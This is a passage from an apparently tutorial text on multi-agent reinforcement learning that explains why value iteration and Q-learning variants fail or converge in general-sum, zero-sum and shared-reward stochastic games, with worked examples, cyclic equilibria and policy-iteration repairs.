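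Value iteration fails to converge here for the same reason as in the gate game. When player 1 switches between two equally good actions, player 1's own value barely changes but player 2's jumps. At the equilibrium values, the switch changes player 2's value of state 1 from 4 to 6. Ozdaglar and colleagues attribute the lack of a general-sum counterpart to Shapley's convergent iteration for zero-sum games to the fact that a general-sum game has no uniquely defined value. That can't explain the failure here, since every one-shot game in this run has only one equilibrium.

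### Same values, different equilibrium

Could a cleverer selection rule get the tie right? Suppose we hand the algorithm the correct values and ask only for the strategies. The joint-action values at the equilibrium are:

| State and action | To player 1 | To player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, keep | 4 | 4 |
| State 1, send | 4 | 6 |
| State 2, keep | 7 | 4 |
| State 2, send | 3 | 4 |

Player 1 is indifferent in state 1 and player 2 is indifferent in state 2, so any mix is an equilibrium of each one-shot game, and nothing in the table favours 2/3 or 5/12. A common rule breaks ties by choosing the action with the larger total payoff. Here it makes player 1 send and player 2 keep, so v^2(1) becomes 6 and v^1(2) becomes 7. With this rule, value iteration leaves the equilibrium in the first round even if it starts there.

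A rule that always returned 2/3 and 5/12 for this table would work for this game but fail for others with the same table. *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2005) describes a family of such games. We add a number x to two of player 1's rewards: the one for sending in state 1 and the one when player 2 keeps in state 2. For any x between −1 and 7/4, the game still has no pure equilibrium.

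When x = 1, player 1 earns 1 for sending and 4 when player 2 keeps. Player 1's indifference in state 1 again gives v^1(1) = 4, but now 1 + ¾ v^1(2) = 4, so v^1(2) = 4. In state 2, player 1 still expects 4 + 3 = 7 if player 2 keeps and 3 if player 2 sends. Player 2's equations haven't changed. All eight joint-action values are therefore the same as before, but 7(1 − q) + 3q now has to equal 4, so q is 3/4 instead of 5/12.

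An algorithm that computes strategies from this table alone must give the same answer for both games, and it can't be right in both. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every NoSDE game has such a twin. In this example, player 1's rewards are higher than before for two of the four actions and lower for none, yet player 1 earns no more from state 1 and loses 4/3 from state 2, because player 2 sends the game back often enough to more than offset the extra reward.

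The table lacks the state values. If we also knew that v^1(2) is 16/3, we could solve 7 − 4q = 16/3 for q, as we did by hand. Zinkevich and colleagues mention in a footnote that storing both kinds of value might avoid the problem, though they knew of no algorithm that did so. Garrido-Merchán combines their theorem with a later hardness result and concludes that dynamic programming as a whole has no counterpart in general-sum stochastic games. The theorem itself rules out only methods that derive stationary strategies from joint-action values alone.

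Most of the well-known methods of the time did exactly that.

### Nash-Q, correlated-Q and friend-or-foe

Q-learning is a version of value iteration for a learner that doesn't know the rewards or transition probabilities. The learner acts, observes the reward and the next state, and moves its estimate of the action's value a little towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Multi-agent versions estimate the values of joint actions, and differ in how they turn these estimates into the value of a state. Chen, Richley and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*, write them all as one Bellman equation, with a different operator for each in place of the maximum.

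Nash-Q uses the players' payoffs at a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game in the next state. Hu and Wellman (2003) proved that it converges in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. Their proof requires that the one-shot games that come up during learning either all have a global optimum, meaning a joint action that is best for every player, or all have a saddle point, meaning an equilibrium at which each player would benefit if the other deviated. The players must also always select equilibria of that type.

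The keep-or-send game breaks these conditions in round 1. In state 1, player 1 wants to keep and player 2 wants player 1 to send, so there is no global optimum. In state 2, both players are best off if player 2 keeps, and player 1 would be worse off if player 2 deviated, so there is no saddle point. As Garrido-Merchán points out, nobody can check the conditions before the run, and in effect they limit the guarantee to cooperative and zero-sum games.

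In practice, Nash-Q can work when the conditions fail. Hu and Wellman tested it on two small grid games that violated them. Learning always converged in the game with a unique set of equilibrium joint-action values, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. In both games, players were more likely to find a jointly optimal path with Nash-Q than with single-agent Q-learning.

Correlated-Q replaces the Nash equilibrium with a correlated equilibrium. A referee draws a joint action from a distribution that all players know, and tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. Correlated equilibria are easier to find than Nash equilibria because linear programming is enough. There are usually many of them, though, so the algorithm still needs a selection rule. The utilitarian rule maximises the players' total payoff,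 while the egalitarian rule maximises the lowest payoff any player gets.

*Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich, 2005) proves that certain variants of correlated-Q converge to stationary correlated equilibria in zero-sum games and in games where the players' interests coincide. For general-sum games, it reports convergence only in experiments on a standard set of test games. In the keep-or-send game, the referee advises only one player in each state, and that player follows the advice only if it names the better action. So correlated-Q and Nash-Q, run as value iteration from zero, both go through the cycle in the table above. A learning version that updates in small steps might behave more smoothly, but even if its joint-action values converged to the correct ones, they would not determine the right strategies.

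*Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) instead has the designer declare in advance whether the other player is a friend or a foe. Each player assumes that a friend will choose whatever is best for that player and that a foe will choose whatever is worst. In both cases, each player's equation contains only that player's own values, so the equations are no longer coupled. The contraction argument therefore works again, and the algorithm always converges.

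It converges to the answer to a different question, though. We can solve both versions by hand for the keep-or-send game:

| Assumption | Player 1's choice | Player 2's choice | Player 1 expects from state 1 | Player 1 gets from state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect a friend | Send | Send | 9 | 0 |
| Both expect a foe | Keep | Keep | 4 | 4 |

If both expect a friend, player 1 sends the game to state 2 and counts on player 2 to keep it there. Player 2 counts on player 1 to send it every time, and sends it back. Player 2 gets what it expected, and player 1 earns nothing. If both expect a foe, both keep, and player 1 misses the 9 it could earn by sending. Neither outcome is an equilibrium. The foe version is still useful because it guarantees that a player earns at least what the algorithm predicts, whatever the opponent does.

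### Cyclic equilibria

Value iteration can produce a repeating cycle of choices. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest treating the whole cycle as the answer instead of waiting for the choices to settle.

A cyclic strategy is a finite list of stationary strategies that the players go through in order and then repeat. It is a cyclic equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating in any state at any point in the cycle. The Bellman equations hardly change, except that each player has a value for every state at each step of the cycle, and these values depend on those at the next step. The original definition uses correlated equilibria, with a referee who has a clock. A stationary equilibrium is a cyclic equilibrium with one step.

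The order needs some care. Each round of value iteration uses the previous round's values as the future, so the rounds run backwards in time. Reversing the five repeating rounds gives this cyclic equilibrium, with the values that the run approaches:

| Step | Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 | v^1(1) | v^2(1) | v^1(2) | v^2(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send | Keep | 6.10 | 6.28 | 9.10 | 4.28 |
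| 2 | Keep | Keep | 5.19 | 2.62 | 8.13 | 4.37 |
| 3 | Keep | Keep | 5.59 | 3.49 | 6.84 | 4.49 |
| 4 | Keep | Send | 6.12 | 4.66 | 5.12 | 4.66 |
| 5 | Send | Send | 6.82 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 4.71 |

Wherever play starts, it soon settles into the same five-step pattern. Player 2 keeps the game in state 2 for steps 1, 2 and 3 and sends it to state 1 at step 4, and player 1 sends it back at step 5. Over these five steps, player 1 earns 3, 3, 3, 0 and 0, and player 2 earns 1, 1, 1, 0 and 3.

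The timing of each player's actions deters the other from deviating. Player 2 would like to send earlier and collect the reward of 3 more often, but if the game reaches state 1 at step 2, 3 or 4, player 1 keeps it there until step 5. Player 1 sends at step 5 because player 2 will then keep for three stages. At every step, each player earns more from their own state than the 4 they get in the stationary equilibrium.

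Unlike the threats discussed earlier, the cycle doesn't depend on the players' past actions. Adding the step to the state again makes the strategies stationary, here in a game with ten states. However, the players have to agree on the current step, and they can't infer it from the game itself.

From any starting guess, value iteration with the utilitarian rule finds an exact cyclic equilibrium of any NoSDE game in finitely many rounds. For general games, the result is approximate. If the values after some round differ by at most ε from those k rounds earlier, the last k strategies in reverse order form a cycle from which no player can gain more than εβ/(1 − β^k) by deviating. Because the values stay within a bounded range, two rounds with values this close eventually occur for any ε > 0. Value iteration therefore always finds an approximate cycle, but it may take a very long time, and the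 cycle itself may be very long.

Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2006), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, show how long with another small game. The players again take turns, and the one whose turn it is can either pass the turn for no reward or quit and end the game. If player 1 quits, player 1 earns 1 and player 2 loses 2. If player 2 quits, player 1 earns 2 and player 2 loses 1. Player 1 would rather wait for player 2 to quit, provided it happens soon enough. This game has no pure stationary equilibrium when β is above 1/2, and the length of its cycle depends heavily on β:

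| Discount factor | Steps in which both pass | Length of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.999999 | 693,146 | 693,149 |

Player 1 is willing to wait for a reward of 2 as long as its discounted value is more than 1, the reward available now. At a discount factor of 0.999999, a reward takes about 693,000 stages to lose half its value, so Player 1 would wait up to about that long. It's hard to imagine real players counting stages over such a long cycle.

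### How often it happens in random games

To test whether these games are rare, Zinkevich and colleagues ran value iteration for 1,000 rounds on randomly generated games with a discount factor of 0.75. They drew each reward at random from the whole numbers 0 to 99 and chose the next state for each joint action at random. They counted a run as converged if the values in the last two rounds differed by at most 0.0001, and as a cycle if the values repeated, to the same accuracy, with a period of at most 100 rounds.

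The first set of test games consisted of turn-taking games with two to five states and two to ten actions, with 1,000 games for each combination. Value iteration failed to reach a stationary equilibrium in at most 120 of the 1,000 games for any combination. About 48% of the failures were games without a pure stationary equilibrium, and these made up at most 5% of all games. In the remaining failures, value iteration missed a pure equilibrium, which requires no randomising. If we accept cycles as answers, the method succeeded in 99.99% of the games.

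Games with simultaneous moves were harder. The researchers generated 100 games per setting, with two or three actions per player in each state, and tried eight rules: friend, foe, a utilitarian Nash rule and five variants of correlated equilibrium. The rules converged to a stationary equilibrium less often as the number of states grew, since a larger game has more places where a cycle can start. With ten states and three actions, all eight rules failed in 26% of the games. The utilitarian correlated rule reached a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

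So cycles are quite common, and most are short, at least in these games. The discount factor of 0.75 probably helps, given what happens to the quitting game as β approaches 1. Greenwald and colleagues also mention cycles in a model of online shops that adjust their prices in response to each other, which suggests cycles aren't peculiar to random rewards.

The problem seems to get worse with more players. Chen and colleagues ran correlated-Q with the utilitarian rule on versions of standard test games with more than two players, and it often failed to converge.

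### Getting to two-thirds after all

For fifteen years, no known algorithm learned the stationary equilibrium of the keep-or-send game. Then *Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (Kash, Sullins and Hofmann, 2020) reported one that did so in experiments.

The method, local no-regret learning (LONR), is based on regret, which is how much more a player would have earned, in hindsight, by always playing the best single action. A no-regret algorithm brings average regret to zero, whatever the rewards are. LONR runs a separate copy of such an algorithm in each state. In every round, it computes the value of each action from the players' current mixed strategies, and each copy then uses those values to update its strategy.

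The theorem about joint-action values doesn't rule this out, because LONR computes the strategy from each copy's running record of past rounds as well as the current values. Two games with the same equilibrium values can produce different records on the way to those values.

Kash and colleagues tried six no-regret algorithms on the game. With all six, the average values approached the correct equilibrium values and player 1's average probability of sending settled, but only two reached the equilibrium probability of 2/3. The other four produced the wrong strategy despite approaching the right values, a gap that Zinkevich and colleagues had described.

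One of the two successful algorithms is a new variant of a method called regret matching. It keeps a running total for each action and adds the action's Bellman error to it whenever the error is positive. The probability of an action is its share of the grand total S:

new π^i(a^i|x) = ( S × π^i(a^i|x) + error⁺ ) / ( S + sum of error⁺ over all actions )

Apart from S, this is the formula that Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford used to prove that an equilibrium exists. Since S grows over time, an error of the same size moves the strategy less and less, which may be why the process settles and doesn't keep overshooting.

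The other is an "optimistic" algorithm that gives extra weight to the latest values, as a guess at what comes next. In simpler games, counting the latest value twice is enough to make the strategies converge, but this game required counting it three times or more. With both successful algorithms, the players' current strategies converged, not just the averages. This also held in 100 runs of each algorithm that updated only the states the players visited.

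Kash and colleagues have no proof that LONR converges in stochastic games. Their theorems cover a single player, and settings in which rewards change over time but transition probabilities don't. With two learners, the transition probabilities each player faces change as the other learns, so the proofs don't apply. LONR also requires each player to know the other's current strategy during training, so it is closer to computing an equilibrium than to learning one by playing.

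*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) uses a different kind of equilibrium, in which players dislike risk and choose better actions more often, but not always. Under certain assumptions on the payoffs, the one-shot game has only one such equilibrium, and small changes in the payoffs cause only small changes in the strategies. This removes both the choice among equilibria and the sudden switches that disrupt value iteration, and Q-learning then converges. The result isn't a Nash equilibrium, since the players still use the worse action some of the time.

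Another option is to give up stationary strategies and accept correlated ones. *Õ(T⁻¹) Convergence to (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria in Full-Information General-Sum Markov Games* (2024) combines no-regret learning with gradual updates of the values. After T rounds, the most any player could gain by deviating is roughly proportional to 1/T. The best earlier rate for correlated equilibria was about T^(−1/4), so halving this gain took 16 times as many rounds instead of twice as many.

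Chen and colleagues let the players pay each other. Their operator splits a two-player game into the total the players can earn together and a zero-sum game over the difference between their payoffs. Neither part contains a coupled pair of equations, and Chen and colleagues prove that the values are unique for any number of states.

In the keep-or-send game, the players earn most together if player 1 always sends and player 2 always keeps, for a total of 15 from state 1 and 16 from state 2. In the contest over the difference, player 1 can secure a lead of 4 from state 1 and 3 from state 2. Each player gets half the total, plus or minus half the lead:

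| Starting state | Player 1, stationary equilibrium | Player 1, side payments | Player 2, stationary equilibrium | Player 2, side payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9.5 | 5.33 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5.33 | 9.5 | 4 | 6.5 |

To carry this out, player 2 pays 2.375 to player 1 for sending the game to state 2, and player 1 then pays 0.625 to player 2 at every stage for keeping it there. Whichever state the game starts in, both do better than in the stationary equilibrium, as long as they can make these payments and stick to the arrangement.

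## Games of pure conflict and games of shared reward

One Bellman equation can replace two when each player's reward determines the other's. This happens in zero-sum games and in games where both players always receive the same reward. Ozdaglar and colleagues place these two classes at opposite ends of the range of games.

### Shapley's equation

If r^2 = −r^1 at every stage, then v^2 = −v^1 for every pair of strategies. Maximising v^2 is the same as minimising v^1, so we can drop the superscript and keep track of player 1's values alone. In each state, the players face a table with a row for each action of player 1, a column for each action of player 2, and these entries:

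Q(x,a^1,a^2) = r(x,a^1,a^2) + β Σ p(y|x,a^1,a^2) v(y)

Player 1 wants a high entry and player 2 wants a low one. Such a table is called a matrix game, and by John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 it has a value, written val. Player 1 has a mix of rows that earns at least val on average against every column, and player 2 has a mix of columns that holds player 1 to at most val against every row. Two mixes are best responses to each other exactly when each gives its player this guarantee. The coupled equations therefore reduce to Shapley's equation:

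v(x) = val [ r(x,a^1,a^2) + β Σ p(y|x,a^1,a^2) v(y) ]

If the tables A and B of two matrix games differ by at most d in every entry, then their values, val(A) and val(B), also differ by at most d. Player 1's best mixed strategy for A earns at least val(A) − d in B, whatever player 2 does, so val(B) is at least val(A) − d. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that val(A) is at least val(B) − d.

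Suppose two guesses v and w differ by at most d in any state. When each is put into the right-hand side of Shapley's equation, the rewards cancel as they do with one player, so the entries of the resulting matrix games differ by at most βd. The values of those games then also differ by at most βd, which makes the right-hand side a contraction with factor β. Shapley's equation therefore has exactly one solution, and value iteration converges to it from any starting guess.

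In the keep-or-send game, one player's switch between two equally good actions could make the other player's value jump. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, because the two players' values are the same number with opposite signs.

Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, presents Shapley's original proof, where gaps shrink by a factor of 1 − s instead of β, with s the smallest probability of stopping after any stage. To show that stationary strategies are enough, the proof considers a version of the game that ends after t stages, when player 1 receives the value of the state reached. Playing an optimal mixed strategy for the matrix game in every state guarantees player 1 at least v(x) in this version. The real game differs only after stage t, and the difference shrinks as t grows because the game is increasingly likely to have stopped by then.

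A zero-sum game may have many stationary equilibria, but they all have the same values. The players don't need to agree on one, because player 1's strategy from one equilibrium and player 2's from another also form an equilibrium.

*Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (Feng and Guo, 2026) extends the contraction argument to games that either player can end. Player 1 receives one payoff if player 1 stops the game and another if player 2 does. These payoffs bound the value of each state from below and above, which preserves the contraction because limiting two numbers to the same range can't move them further apart. Rewards may also grow without bound as the state grows, as when the cost of serving a queue rises with its length. Feng and Guo then measure the gap between two value functions relative to a weight that grows with the state,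 and still get a contraction if the weight's expected growth per stage is slow enough compared with discounting.

### An example with one live state

Suppose that each player has two actions and β = 1/2. Player 1 earns 1 if the players choose top and left or bottom and right, and 0 otherwise. Play continues in the same state after top and left, and ends after any other pair. If v is the value of the state, the matrix game is:

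| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 + v/2 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

A table with a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the value ab/(a + b), as long as both are positive. Shapley's equation is therefore

v = (1 + v/2) / (2 + v/2)

or v² + 3v − 2 = 0, and the positive solution is v = (√17 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.562. Each player uses the first action with probability 1 − v ≈ 0.438. So although top and left is now worth 1.28, more than bottom and right, player 1 plays top less than half the time. Playing it more often would allow player 2 to choose right and pay less.

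Value iteration from zero gives 0.5, 0.556 and 0.561. The theorem guarantees only that the error at least halves in each round, but here it shrinks about tenfold. The game continues only if both players choose their first action, which happens with probability 0.438² ≈ 0.19, so after discounting, an error in the future value changes the present value by only about a tenth as much.

### Learning the values from play

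Minimax-Q, which Littman introduced in 1994, is the Q-learning version of this value iteration. After the players take actions a^1 and a^2 in state x, receive r and arrive in y, it updates its estimate of the joint-action value:

new Q(x,a^1,a^2) = (1 − α) Q(x,a^1,a^2) + α [ r + β val Q(y,·,·) ]

where α is a small step size and Q(y,·,·) is the whole table of estimates for state y. Ordinary Q-learning has a maximum in place of val. To compute val, the learner solves a linear program, which finds the largest number z for which some mix of rows earns at least z against every column.

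As Garrido-Merchán notes, Littman's 1994 paper did not prove convergence. Szepesvári and Littman proved it in 1999, using the contraction property. Their proof assumes that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and that the players keep trying every pair of actions in every state.

Like the foe version of friend-or-foe learning, minimax-Q assumes that the opponent tries to minimize the learner's reward. In a zero-sum game this assumption is correct, and the result is an equilibrium strategy. The strategy is cautious because it doesn't exploit an opponent who plays badly.

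### Is a zero-sum game a simple MDP?

Prasad and Bhatnagar write that zero-sum stochastic games are easy to solve because they "can be cast as simple Markov decision processes". This fairly describes value iteration, which works as it does in a Markov decision process, with the same guaranteed convergence rate, once val replaces the maximum.

Taken literally, though, the claim is false. If the rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor of a finite MDP are rational, its values are rational too. In the example above, all the numbers that define the game are rational, but its value contains √17. So no procedure that only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides the numbers in a zero-sum game can turn it into a finite MDP with the same value. The claim is closer to true when the players take turns, because each matrix then has a single row or column, so val is a maximum or minimum and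 pure strategies are enough.

Policy iteration, the other standard method for MDPs, doesn't carry over directly. With one player, it computes the exact values of a strategy, switches to the best action in each state given those values, and repeats until nothing changes. In the two-state MDP at the start, always staying gives values of 4 and 6. Moving is then worth ¾ × 6 = 4.5, which is better than 4, so the player switches. The new values are 36/7 and 48/7, and no further switch helps. One switch finds the exact solution, while value iteration took 22 rounds to get within 0.01 of it. The method can't cycle because each new strategy is at least as good as the last in every state.

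In a game of pure conflict, one player wants to raise the values and the other wants to lower them. We have to decide which values to compute before solving the matrix games again.

In *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp proposed a method for games that go on forever. In the discounted version, we take player 1's mixes from the matrix games and compute what they earn against player 2's best response. We then put these values into the matrix games to get player 1's next mixes. What player 1 can guarantee never falls from one round to the next. To see why, suppose the current strategy guarantees v(x) from each state x. If the players receive v from the next state on, the new mixes earn at least v(x) from every state x. Repeating this argument stage by stage shows that the new strategy also guarantees at least v. The method always converges, but each round requires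 solving an MDP to find player 2's best response.

In 1969, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a cheaper method, which computes the value of the pair of strategies that the matrix games produce. This requires only a system of linear equations. For the example with √17, starting from a guess of zero, the three methods give:

| Round | Value iteration | Hoffman and Karp | Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak |
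|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500000 | 0.500000 | 0.571429 |
| 2 | 0.555556 | 0.555556 | 0.561555 |
| 3 | 0.560976 | 0.560976 | 0.561553 |
| Solution | 0.561553 | 0.561553 | 0.561553 |

Hoffman and Karp's method gains nothing over value iteration in this game, because player 2's best response is always to play right, which ends the game immediately. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method amounts to Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. It takes the tangent line at the current guess and jumps to where that line crosses zero, which is very accurate near a solution. According to Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Van der Wal found in 1978 that this method was faster in practice than value iteration.

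### A cycle between 12 and 4

The value of a pair of strategies does not guarantee either player a payoff. Garrido-Merchán gives a game worth 4.74 to player 1 in which one pair of strategies earns that player 6.71, because player 2's strategy is a poor choice. In a method that relies on such values, errors of this kind can lead to further errors.

Van der Wal found a game in which they do. Ren, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games*, work through it with the signs reversed. The discount factor is 3/4 and there is again a single live state. Top and left earns player 1 3, bottom and left earns 2, and bottom and right earns 1, and play continues after each of these. Top and right earns 6, but then play ends with probability 2/3. The matrix game is:

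| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 + ¾v | 6 + ¼v |
| Bottom | 2 + ¾v | 1 + ¾v |

The solution is v = 8, with player 1 choosing top and player 2 choosing right. Suppose instead that the players start with top and left, which is worth 12 if they repeat these choices forever. With a future worth 12, player 2 would rather pay 6 for a good chance of ending the game, so chooses right. Player 1 would rather keep the game going, so chooses bottom. If they repeat bottom and right forever, player 1 earns only 1 per stage, for a total of 4. With a future worth only 4, player 2 no longer wants to pay 6 to end the game and returns to left, while player 1 returns to top. The value is 12 again, so the method alternates between 12 and 4 forever.

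The method finds the right pair in one step from any starting guess strictly between 6 and 10, but it cycles from any guess below 6 or above 10, including zero. Hoffman and Karp's method does not cycle. If player 1 starts with bottom, the guarantee is 4 in the first round and 8 in the second.

As a compromise, Ren and colleagues suggest replacing the opponent's exact best response with a smooth approximation that gives more weight to the actions that hurt player 1 most. The instability also appeared outside small artificial games when they tested the idea with neural networks that steered a simulated car along a path while an adversary pushed it sideways. A method that evaluated the current pair of strategies averaged a final score of −280, with a standard deviation of 380 between training runs. The smoothed version, which differed only in how it computed target values, averaged −5.2 with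 a standard deviation of 0.7.

### A repair that failed and one that works

In 1991, Filar and Tolwinski tried to fix Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's algorithm by shortening its steps. They measured progress by the sum, over all states, of the squared difference between the two sides of Shapley's equation. If a full step doesn't reduce this sum by enough, the algorithm tries shorter steps until one does. In Van der Wal's game, the difference is −2 at v = 12 and +2 at v = 4. A full step from either value leads to the other and leaves the squared difference unchanged, but half a step lands on the solution, v = 8.

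Filar and Tolwinski also published a proof that the method always converges, and it was the standard repair for decades. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, show that the proof has a gap. Their counterexample has three states and a discount factor of 0.6. Player 1 has no decisions to make, so the game is an MDP for player 2.

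In state 1, player 1 receives −0.71 from player 2, who then moves the game to state 2 or state 3. Player 1 receives −0.5 forever in state 2 and +0.5 forever in state 3, so player 2 should choose state 2. But with a starting guess of zero, the two states look equally good. If the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of state 3, its step raises the estimated value of state 3 and lowers that of state 2. After a step of any size α > 0, player 2 prefers state 2, and the sum of squares has changed by about 0.12α + 1.13α². This change is always positive, so no step reduces the sum, and the algorithm searches forever for one that does.

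The proof assumed that a short enough step always reduces the sum of squares. That is true where the sum varies smoothly, but the sum can have a kink at a tie. In this game, the original method without the safeguard would take the full step, identify state 2 as better, and find the solution in the next round. Filar and Tolwinski's theorem assumed a different starting guess, so Badger and colleagues give a similar game in which the safeguarded method also fails from that guess.

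They then propose a simpler safeguard, called residual conditioned policy iteration (RCPI). It measures progress by the largest difference between the two sides of Shapley's equation in any state. The simplest version accepts the value of the current pair if this difference has shrunk to at most β times its previous size. Otherwise, it discards the result and takes an ordinary value iteration step, which always shrinks the difference that much. Another version first tries to repair the rejected values with a few rounds of value iteration.

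In Van der Wal's game, the simplest version of the method rejects the jump from 12 to 4 and moves to 10 instead, then reaches 8 in at most two more rounds. Apart from rounding errors, the method needs no more rounds than the worst-case bound for value iteration.

Badger and colleagues timed the algorithms on randomly generated games, with 20 to 100 states in the small set and 200 to 1,000 in the large one. The median times in seconds were:

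| Method | Small games | Large games | Always converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 3.4 | 253.0 | Yes |
| Hoffman and Karp | 0.5 | No result | Yes |
| Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak | 0.3 | 2.3 | No |
| Filar and Tolwinski | 0.3 | 2.4 | No |
| RCPI | 0.3 | 2.3 | Yes |

RCPI was about 110 times as fast as value iteration on the large games. The unsafe methods had almost the same median times as RCPI, so its advantage over them is reliability. Badger and colleagues also tested robust MDPs, in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities within given limits. On large inventory problems of this type, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method, one of the unsafe ones, got stuck in a cycle. RCPI's speed-up varied by problem, and was only about twofold on one in which a gambler decides how much to bet.

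### When both players receive the same reward

If r^1 = r^2 = r, both players have the same value for every pair of strategies, and we can find the best outcome by treating each pair of actions as a single action:

v(x) = max over (a^1,a^2) of [ r(x,a^1,a^2) + β Σ p(y|x,a^1,a^2) v(y) ]

When the players share a reward, the game is an MDP over pairs of actions, so value iteration and policy iteration work without changes. The best pair of strategies is also an equilibrium, because if the players can't do better by changing both strategies, neither can do better by changing one.

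The converse is false. Suppose there is one state, and both players earn 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. The joint maximisation gives 2/(1 − β), but the coupled equations have three solutions:

| Equilibrium | Value to both players | With β = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both always choose A | 2/(1 − β) | 8 |
| Both always choose B | 1/(1 − β) | 4 |
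| Each chooses A with probability 1/3 | (2/3)/(1 − β) | 2.67 |

In the second solution, a player who switches to A alone receives 0 now and 3 from later stages, which is less than the 4 from staying with B. If both players switched, they would each receive 2 + 3 = 5, even if they returned to B afterwards. The coupled equations only rule out gains from one player changing alone, so the second solution still satisfies them. In the third solution, A is worth 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 at each stage and B is worth 1 × 2/3 = 2/3, so neither player has a reason to change.

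In the earlier game with two meeting places, the players disagreed about which equilibrium was best. Here they agree, but they can still end up in a worse one. More states make this problem worse. If five states each contain this game and the players can't influence the transitions, choosing any of the three equilibria in each state solves the equations, so there are 3^5 = 243 solutions.

Players with a shared reward cannot freely combine strategies from different equilibria, as they can in a zero-sum game. If "both choose A" and "both choose B" are equilibria, the players earn nothing when one chooses A and the other chooses B, even if both equilibria are optimal. Garrido-Merchán therefore distinguishes between a central planner, for whom the game is exactly an MDP, and separate players, who also need a way to agree on the same solution.

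His example of how badly this can go is a one-shot game with a penalty for failing to coordinate. Both players receive the amount in the table:

| | Player 2: first | Player 2: second | Player 2: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: first | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Player 1: second | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Player 1: third | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The pairs worth 10, 6 and 4 are all equilibria. If player 1 expects player 2 to choose uniformly at random, the marginal values of player 1's actions are −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33, so the third action looks best, although it belongs to the worst of the three equilibria. The same is true for player 2. The joint-action values show that 10 is available, but the two penalties obscure this when each player averages over an unpredictable partner's actions. Players who learn independently therefore risk missing the best equilibrium.

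### Potential games

A single function can also guide both players when their rewards differ. A stochastic game is a potential game if there is a function Φ of the state and the two strategies such that, whenever one player changes strategy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ:

v^1(x) under (σ, π^2) − v^1(x) under (π^1, π^2) = Φ(x) under (σ, π^2) − Φ(x) under (π^1, π^2)

and the same for player 2. With shared rewards, Φ is simply the common value. In general, the players may earn different amounts as long as Φ accounts for what each gains by changing strategy. A pair of strategies that maximises Φ from every state is an equilibrium, since any change that helped a player would raise Φ further.

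Maximising a potential function Φ guarantees an equilibrium but not necessarily a good outcome, whereas maximising the common value of a shared-reward game gives the best outcome for everyone. For one round of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, we can set Φ to 0 when both players cooperate, 2 when exactly one defects and 3 when both do, since a player gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. Φ is largest when both defect, and each player then earns 1 instead of the 3 they would earn if both cooperated.

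Every finite potential game has an equilibrium in pure stationary strategies. If the players start from any pure pair and take turns switching to better pure strategies, Φ rises in some state and falls in none, so they can never return to an earlier pair and must eventually stop. In the keep-or-send game, the best responses form a cycle, so it is not a potential game.

That game also shows that having a potential for the rewards in each state isn't enough. In each state, only one player has a choice, so that player's reward serves as a potential for the state taken alone. The circle arises because each player's choice of the next state affects the two players' future rewards differently.

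## Two robots collecting objects: the equations as a minimisation problem

Finding an equilibrium becomes a maximisation problem if the game has a potential function, but many general-sum games don't have one. In any game, though, we can measure how far a guess is from solving the coupled Bellman equations and try to reduce that distance to zero. Mangasarian and Stone did this in 1964 for games with a single state. *Nonlinear programming and stationary equilibria in stochastic games* (Filar, Schultz and colleagues, 1991) extended the idea to many states, and Filar and Vrieze included the two-player version in their textbook *Competitive Markov Decision Processes*. Prasad and Bhatnagar tried it on a game in which two robots collect objects from a grid.

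### The total and its constraints

The unknowns are the values and strategies of both players. The quantity to minimise is

f = Σ [ v^i(x) − Σ π^i(a^i|x) Q^i(x,a^i) ]

where the outer sum runs over both players and all states, and the inner sum over player i's actions. Each bracket compares the guessed value of a state with what player i would get by following π^i for one stage and then receiving the guessed value of the next state. At an equilibrium, with the correct values, every bracket is zero.

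The converse fails. Prasad and Bhatnagar point out that every pair of strategies has values that make f zero, namely the ones it actually earns:

v^i = (I − βP)⁻¹ R^i

This is the one-player formula with player i's expected rewards R^i. In the gate game, for example, "always stay, always open" has a total of zero but is not an equilibrium. For these strategies f can also go below zero, because lowering all the guessed values by 1 lowers every bracket by 1 − β.

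The missing part is the earlier condition that no Bellman error is positive:

Q^i(x,a^i) ≤ v^i(x) for every player, state and action

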